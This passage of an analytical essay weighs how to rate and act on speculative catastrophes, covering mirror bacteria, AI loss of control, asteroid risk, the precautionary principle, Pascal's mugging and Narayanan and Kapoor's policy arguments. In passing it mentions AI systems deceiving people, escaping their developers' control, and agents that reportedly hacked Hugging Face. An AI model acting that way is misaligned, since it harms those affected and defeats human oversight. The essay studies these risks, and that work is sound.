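Mirror bacteria are one of several speculative catastrophes that fit this pattern. The case for the danger is almost entirely theoretical, so in Fox's terms it is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it to be probable. Under Uuk and colleagues' rules it would at best be speculative, because there are no studies of it to score. Both descriptions are correct because they answer different questions, but someone who combines them into a single scale has to decide whether a good argument without tests ranks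 above or below a bad test with a positive result.

The distinction between argument and evidence isn't always sharp. The case for nuclear winter involves both, because it is a causal model whose parts scientists have compared with real fires and smoke. A Bayesian can also object that good arguments and good observations both change a person's credence. They do, but an argument that future AI systems will deceive people loses its force if one of its assumptions is wrong, while an observation of deception by an AI system supports a claim about that system whatever anyone thinks of the theory. Fox presents the definitions as a useful working vocabulary and says he doesn't know whether anyone could formally establish their correctness.

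Uuk and colleagues say that weak results from current systems don't disconfirm the theoretical arguments for loss of control, since the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. This need not be evasive, because under Fox's definitions the scenario can remain plausible even when tests fail to make it probable. The position is reasonable as long as its defenders can say which results would count against the argument. If no test of any existing system could count against it, the argument would also be hard to support.

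### What a second dimension keeps

Reporting likelihood and knowledge separately avoids most of these problems. The table gives both for three earlier estimates, with illustrative grades of knowledge. The first two estimates are for the event itself, which people might survive.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, in a century | 1 in 120,000 | Strong: astronomers have traced nearly all the orbits |
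| Eruption on the scale of Toba, in a century | 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 600 | Medium: a sparse geological record |
| Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 1 to 40 per cent (Carlsmith's low and high figures) | Weak: an argument, with artificial tests of some early steps |

The asteroid is the least likely risk in this table and the best understood. If a single scale of plausibility were used instead, readers could mistake a well-established small risk for a poorly supported large one, or the reverse, wherever the asteroid was placed. The second column can also be used to calculate expected losses, which is impossible with a label such as "weakly plausible", although a range of 1 to 40 per cent gives only a range of losses.

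Rating the strength of evidence separately from the estimated probability also lets us describe how a hazard changes. With asteroids, the evidence became much stronger while the estimated chance of a near-term impact fell. A single scale could not show both changes. With the hack of Hugging Face, the estimate may instead rise as the evidence improves.

What we know about a risk may need more than one rating. The climate panel's grid rates the amount of evidence separately from the agreement about it, which would distinguish some of the cases that "speculative" lumps together. Autonomous replication might have "medium evidence, low agreement", while a property that nobody had tested would have "limited evidence" and no results to agree about. A researcher who read these ratings would know whether to run a first experiment or find out why two existing ones disagree.

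The objection that a range of probabilities makes the second grade unnecessary holds only if the range always reflects how much someone knows. Raices Cruz notes that the gap between a lower and an upper probability can reflect the strength of a person's knowledge, but two assessors can also give the same range on very different evidence, just as they can give the same single figure.

A more serious objection is that the grade for knowledge is also a judgement, as the speaker from the University of Stavanger accepts. Raters who can't agree which studies are better than average won't agree exactly on how strong a whole field's knowledge is. But they would at least be disagreeing about the evidence. When two people argue over whether a catastrophe is "plausible", one may be talking about its likelihood and the other about the case that it could happen, and they may not notice the difference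 for a long time.

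## What may be decided on such weak estimates

Governments have to decide what to do about speculative catastrophes long before anyone can establish how likely they are. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base those decisions on the published probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They don't object to people making such forecasts, or to companies using them. But they think a government that restricts what people may do must explain its reasons to them, and that nobody can explain these probabilities.

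### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways, all of which fail for extinction by AI. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, where a different choice of data might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons, but none of these shows whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

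A forecaster can use a theory to estimate some risks. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government, so forecasts that depend on them rest on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

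A forecaster might still ask people to trust her because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other also reports it, unless it is below 1 per cent, in which case she reports 1 per cent. She therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

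That is too strong, because the huge numbers come from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the second forecaster gives a probability of 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. By her figures, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If none happens, she has probably been overestimating. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore be enough to detect this habit, but not to determine how much it affects her answer about extinction.

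The numbers may not even convey much, because people interpret them so differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word only for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears.

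### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone involved in policy makes claims about the future, and that calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast, but one that is harder to check. Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. But unlike forecasters of speculative catastrophes, these forecasters had many past wars to draw on and could check their forecast within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that kind, and recommend them for AI milestones such as effects on the labour market.

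A better reply is that unreliable estimates weaken the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on their essay that someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated can't be confident of either claim. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also do some good if it is high.

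Another reader pointed out that even an accurate p(doom) doesn't measure how much a policy would change the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would divert it. The probability of disaster would be close to zero, but only because of the effort to divert the asteroid, so it would be absurd to cancel that effort because the risk was low. With AI, it is hard even to say what "no effort" would mean, because companies already work on making their products controllable as part of their ordinary business.

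Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good argument against a ban based on one survey's median estimate. However, the belief that the technology is safe is also controversial, and the people who would bear the risk can reasonably reject it.

### What they have said since

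Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025). They reject cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe because the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the probabilities, and it is often unclear whether those effects would be good or bad. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate economic power. Releasing models openly would have the opposite effects. They therefore consider a compromise between the two approaches unlikely to work, and recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

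They call this approach resilience, meaning that society prepares to absorb harm wherever it comes from. Most of their proposals fit this description, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they also advise governments to cautiously pursue some measures, such as open release, that might make a superintelligent system harder to control. That advice makes sense only for someone who thinks such a system is fairly unlikely, or that people could change course in time, so it depends on a probability they have declined to give.

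The essay also calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, a "speculative risk". Narayanan and Kapoor use the term for any risk that might turn out to be zero once people learn more. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. The astronomers' figure rested on excellent data, so a risk can be speculative in this sense even when the evidence is strong. Such a risk can still deserve attention, as it would have been unwise to ignore YR4 while the measurements were coming in. The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, and its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category and then giving them low priority.

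*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and colleagues, nonetheless reports substantial agreement on policy priorities between the essay *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology, and concluded that its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has been demonstrated, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They say such measures need stronger justification, but accept that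 precaution is sometimes warranted.

Their main practical argument is that restrictions would gain very little time, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They cite the US government's attempt to control encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those controls, which would have weakened the technology that now protects online banking. The comparison suits their subject, the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states. It is less helpful for a system that escapes its developers' control, because encryption software does not act on its own, whereas OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face two months after the essay came out.

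### Damage, evidence and remedy

The precautionary principle lets people act without a reliable probability. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* explains that, as a decision rule, the principle consists of a damage condition, an evidence condition and a remedy. If the damage would be bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough, people should adopt the remedy. For mirror bacteria, the damage is an organism that spreads and kills without limit, the evidence is what biologists know about immune systems, and the remedy is to stop trying to make one.

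Most defenders of the principle accept that precautions against worse outcomes require less evidence. Carter and Peterson imagine a reactor whose failure would kill either ten people or ten billion, and it would be very odd to demand equally strong evidence in both cases. Taken alone, though, this rule leads to paranoia. If the required evidence kept falling as the stakes rose, a bad enough outcome would call for precautions without any evidence, and people would have to guard against the cosmologist's simulation being switched off.

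A defender of the principle can avoid this by applying the two rules in order. A scenario must first meet a minimum standard of evidence, which is the same however terrible the outcome. Among the scenarios that meet it, worse ones need less further evidence to justify action. Signs that a scenario meets the minimum include a mechanism that scientists understand, a precedent, and independent lines of evidence. Mirror bacteria have no precedent, but they would probably pass because scientists understand the mechanism. The simulation would fail because it has none of these signs.

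Even when a threat passes the test, the response should be proportionate, and its side effects shouldn't be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent. The precautionary principle isn't needed where probabilities are well established. An agency that tracks asteroids, for example, can compare costs and expected benefits in the ordinary way. The principle is meant for hazards whose probability might be anywhere from, say, 0.001 to 10 per cent. If that whole range is realistic, a precautionary planner prepares for a probability of 10 per cent.

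Carter and Peterson see a difficulty in letting the standard depend on severity, because people disagree about how severe a loss is. In 2012 a rare spider was found on the site of a $15 million highway project in Texas, and construction stopped for weeks. Environmentalists thought its extinction would be a serious loss, but the builders disagreed. Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, answers that every rule for public decisions has to settle conflicts of interest. The problem is milder for human extinction, which would kill both groups, though they could still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

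### Combining a probability with its reliability

Carter and Peterson's second puzzle matters more for speculative risks. Suppose that an assessor puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that her assessment is right. The obvious way to combine the two figures is to multiply them:

0.01 × 0.000000001 = 0.00000000001, or 1 in 100 billion.

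The risk now looks a hundred times smaller because the assessment is bad. That can't be right, since someone who distrusts a safety assessment should worry more. One could instead multiply 0.01 by the probability that the substance is safe, but that gives it only about a 1 per cent chance of being safe. Carter and Peterson say that this at least moves the answer in the right direction, but that nobody has given a reason to do the calculation this way round. Steglich-Petersen's reason is that whoever proposes an activity should have to prove it safe. Carter and Peterson reply that a rule about who must supply the evidence doesn't determine how to do the arithmetic.

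Keeping the probability and its reliability as separate figures doesn't work well either, because a regulator would need a cut-off for each. A substance with a far lower estimated risk than an alternative could then fail because its estimate was slightly less reliable.

Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments shows what has gone wrong. Each multiplication leaves out a term. The probability of harm is

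0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × (probability of harm if the assessment is wrong).

The first calculation treats the missing probability as 0 and the second treats it as 1. If it is actually 1 in 1,000, the total is also about 1 in 1,000. Steglich-Petersen gives a similar example. If he isn't sure whether the weather forecast he has just read was for Baltimore or Chicago, his doubt is no reason to expect more thunderstorms in Baltimore. Carter and Peterson agree, but say that most risks that reach public debate are not negligible, so doubt about a reassuring figure should usually raise the estimate for those risks. This is a claim about the missing probability, and an assessor would still have to support it for the hazard in question.

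Another solution keeps the multiplication but fixes the outcome at the worst realistic case. Suppose a model gives a 10 per cent chance that the North Sea will rise by two metres this century, and the model has an even chance of being sound. The product is 5 per cent, and a less reliable model would weaken the case for preparing for two metres. On this view, Carter and Peterson were misled because they let the outcome vary. Doubt about a forecast of one metre is a reason to worry about two, but there is no larger rise to worry about if two metres is already the worst realistic case.

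This works for alarming estimates. If the only reason to expect a catastrophe is an argument that may be unsound, doubt about the argument should make people less worried, as it does with Carlsmith's. But the cancer estimate in the puzzle is reassuring, so doubting it should make the same outcome seem more likely. Which way doubt should move an estimate depends on what there would be reason to believe without that estimate.

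### Furedi on worst-case thinking

The sociologist Frank Furedi thinks precaution has already done harm. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he argues that officials have stopped asking how likely a disaster is and now ask what could possibly go wrong, a question to which any disaster is an answer. He thinks people then start to treat possible disasters as probable, and claim that the danger is too great to wait for evidence. (His term "possibilistic" is unrelated to the mathematical theory of possibility.)

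Furedi's most powerful example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003, where precaution became an argument for starting a war rather than for holding back. President Bush said that America could not wait for "the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud. Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary, was asked about evidence and said that its absence did not prove there was no threat. Furedi points out that environmentalists have defended precaution in almost the same words.

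The Iraq war is strong evidence against acting on a possibility alone, but weaker evidence against the full precautionary principle, which sets a minimum standard of evidence and requires that the remedy be no worse than the threat. A war could itself lead to disaster, so anyone who applied worst-case thinking consistently would have applied it to the invasion too. Furedi could fairly answer that frightened governments don't follow the full principle. Comparing the remedy with the threat also requires some estimate of how likely the threat is, which brings back the weighing of probabilities that precaution was supposed to replace.

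Some of his other examples fit less well. For example, he criticises a panel that told the US Congress in 2008 that a biological terrorist attack was likely by 2013. That was a claim about probability with a date, so people could later check it, unlike a warning that something might happen some day.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Expected value calculations can also give wild scenarios too much weight. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an existential catastrophe would be so large that even a tiny cut in its probability could plausibly have a very high expected value. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million then saves 100 million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe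 in God.

Philosophers call the finite version Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a woman for £10 and says that if she refuses, he will use hidden powers to kill 10³⁰ people in another universe. She thinks the probability that he is telling the truth is 1 in 10²⁰. The expected number of deaths if she refuses is then 10 billion, so it seems she should pay. If she gives a lower probability, he can threaten to kill more people.

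She could reply that her credence should fall at least as fast as his number grows, so adding zeros doesn't help him. She could also say that he is just as likely to kill those people if she pays, so the two possibilities cancel out. Or she could ignore probabilities below some threshold, as regulators have done for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea in the 1980s, when it faced a long list of substances that could in principle cause cancer. The practice is called *de minimis*, after a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson mention food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion, a risk so small that taking precautions against it would be absurd.

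A risk threshold for individuals does not transfer easily to extinction. If all 8 billion people each faced that 1 in 19 billion risk, the expected number of deaths would be 0.4. At a one-in-a-million risk each, it would be 8,000. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction also gives 8,000 expected deaths, but the actual number would be either zero or 8 billion.

Thresholds also have a logical weakness, because anyone can get below them by dividing a risk into smaller ones. Suppose a government ignores probabilities under one in a million. If a catastrophe could happen by any of 1,000 separate routes, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the government would ignore every route, even though their total probability is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold. The same happens if a laboratory assesses its risk one experiment at a time, or if a country assesses its risk one year at a time.

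Applying the threshold to the total risk of extinction from every cause, the natural fix, would never justify ignoring a risk, because that total is above one in a million on almost any estimate. If the government instead applies the threshold to the difference that each decision makes, it will ignore nearly every decision, since few change the risk of extinction by as much as one in a million. A minimum standard of evidence is harder to evade by dividing a hazard into a thousand versions, because doing so does not weaken the evidence for the mechanism they share.

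### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks, by contrast, that public debate pays too little attention to unlikely disasters. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the potential damage, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He criticizes a *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering", arguing that the journal had assembled nothing like the expertise it would need to dismiss the warnings of leading researchers.

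Price compares this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the human species, Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on what is acceptable. With about three serious accidents a year and 100,000 flights a day, that risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight.

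Nobody in the debate gives an estimate close to that figure. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12 per cent is 12,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, since flights are repeated and the development of AI happens once, but no choice of unit would account for so large a difference.

Price considers Pascal's mugging as an objection to his principle. If tiny probabilities matter, the principle might forbid almost anything that someone claims could cause a large enough disaster. He answers that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The first answer is better, because a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a large number of victims, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that the claimed probabilities have no basis. Price can say that, unlike a mugger, the people making these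 claims know the technology and have published their arguments for others to examine.

Price and Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price places it on those who would set the risk aside, because wrongly ignoring it could mean losing everything. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who would restrict people's freedom. Both views can be right, because they concern different decisions. A low bar is appropriate for investigating a danger, since an investigation is cheap and rarely hurts anyone. It is less obviously appropriate for a ban, which may be expensive and may cause harm of its own. The slogan doesn't account for these drawbacks, because it considers only the size of the bang.

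### One decision under four rules

A hypothetical case shows how far the rules can diverge. A new technology would bring benefits worth £60 billion but might kill all 8 billion people alive. The government values each life at £1.25 million, so the loss would be £10,000 trillion. Its advisers give 1 per cent of their confidence to an alarming model, in which the risk is 1 in 1,000, and 99 per cent to a reassuring model, in which the risk is 1 in a billion. The mean risk is about 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss is about £100 billion.

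The government can allow the technology, ban it, or postpone it for a year and pay for a study that will show which model is right. The study and the delay together cost £3 billion.

| Rule | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, deciding now | Ban | An expected loss of £100 billion exceeds the £60 billion benefit |
| Ignore risks below 1 in 10,000 | Allow | The mean is only 1 in 100,000 |
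| Precaution, if the alarming model meets the evidence standard | Ban | The worst realistic risk is 1 in 1,000 |
| Precaution, if it does not | Allow | The scenario has not earned a response |
| Buy more evidence | Postpone and study | The answer will probably make the technology safe to use |

Lowering the threshold to one in a million would reverse the second recommendation, and the case gives no basis for deciding which threshold is correct. The precautionary recommendation depends entirely on a judgement about the alarming model that two careful officials might make differently. The recommendation to ban, based on expected value, would change if the advisers' confidence in the alarming model fell from 1 per cent to below 0.6 per cent, and nobody can judge a speculative model that precisely.

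The study is much less sensitive. It will most likely support the reassuring model, and the government can then allow the technology, so its expected value is

0.99 × £60 billion − £3 billion ≈ £56 billion.

Banning the technology is worth £0, and allowing it at once is worth minus £40 billion. The study remains the best choice for any confidence in the alarming model between about 0.03 per cent and 95 per cent, so two officials whose estimates differ by a factor of 3,000 could agree on it. Paying for more evidence is also consistent with maximising expected value, as long as the study is included among the options.

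A real study would be less reliable. If it wrongly raised the alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases and missed the danger in 10 per cent of dangerous ones, it would still be worth about £40 billion. If it missed the danger in half of the dangerous ones, it would be worth less than £1 billion, because the government would sometimes rely on it to allow a dangerous technology. If the government also counted future people and so valued the loss at 10,000 times as much, a ban would have the higher expected value even if everyone were certain of the reassuring model.

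### Policies that seek evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar recommendation without the arithmetic. In their 2025 essay, they ask governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and to judge every AI policy partly by its effect on what people can learn. They want more money for research into how criminals actually use AI, better monitoring of failures, and joint projects between researchers who disagree. They also want policymakers to explain which kinds of evidence would change their decisions. Some of this requires laws, because companies have no reason to publish some of what they know about their systems.

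Stephen Casper and his co-authors made the fullest case for "evidence-seeking policies" in a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy. They argued that if governments demand strong evidence before they regulate anything, they will systematically neglect some risks, so the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the dangers. A government that asks for proof but does nothing to obtain it in practice allows the technology.

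*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, argues that governments can't wait until such systems exist, because building the necessary expertise and institutions will take years. This preparation is a much smaller step than a ban, and the proposal's starting point, a "real possibility" of such AI within ten years, is enough to justify it.

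Evidence is hardest to gather for the most speculative hazards. The invented study took a year, endangered nobody and gave a clear answer, but the decisive experiment on mirror bacteria would create the hazard, and a realistic test of whether an AI system can escape human control might do the same. Officials may also be unable to wait if a competitor in another country goes ahead. They then have to decide on the evidence they can get safely, which for mirror bacteria includes experiments on mirror-image molecules and for AI includes careful investigation of incidents such as the Hugging Face hack.
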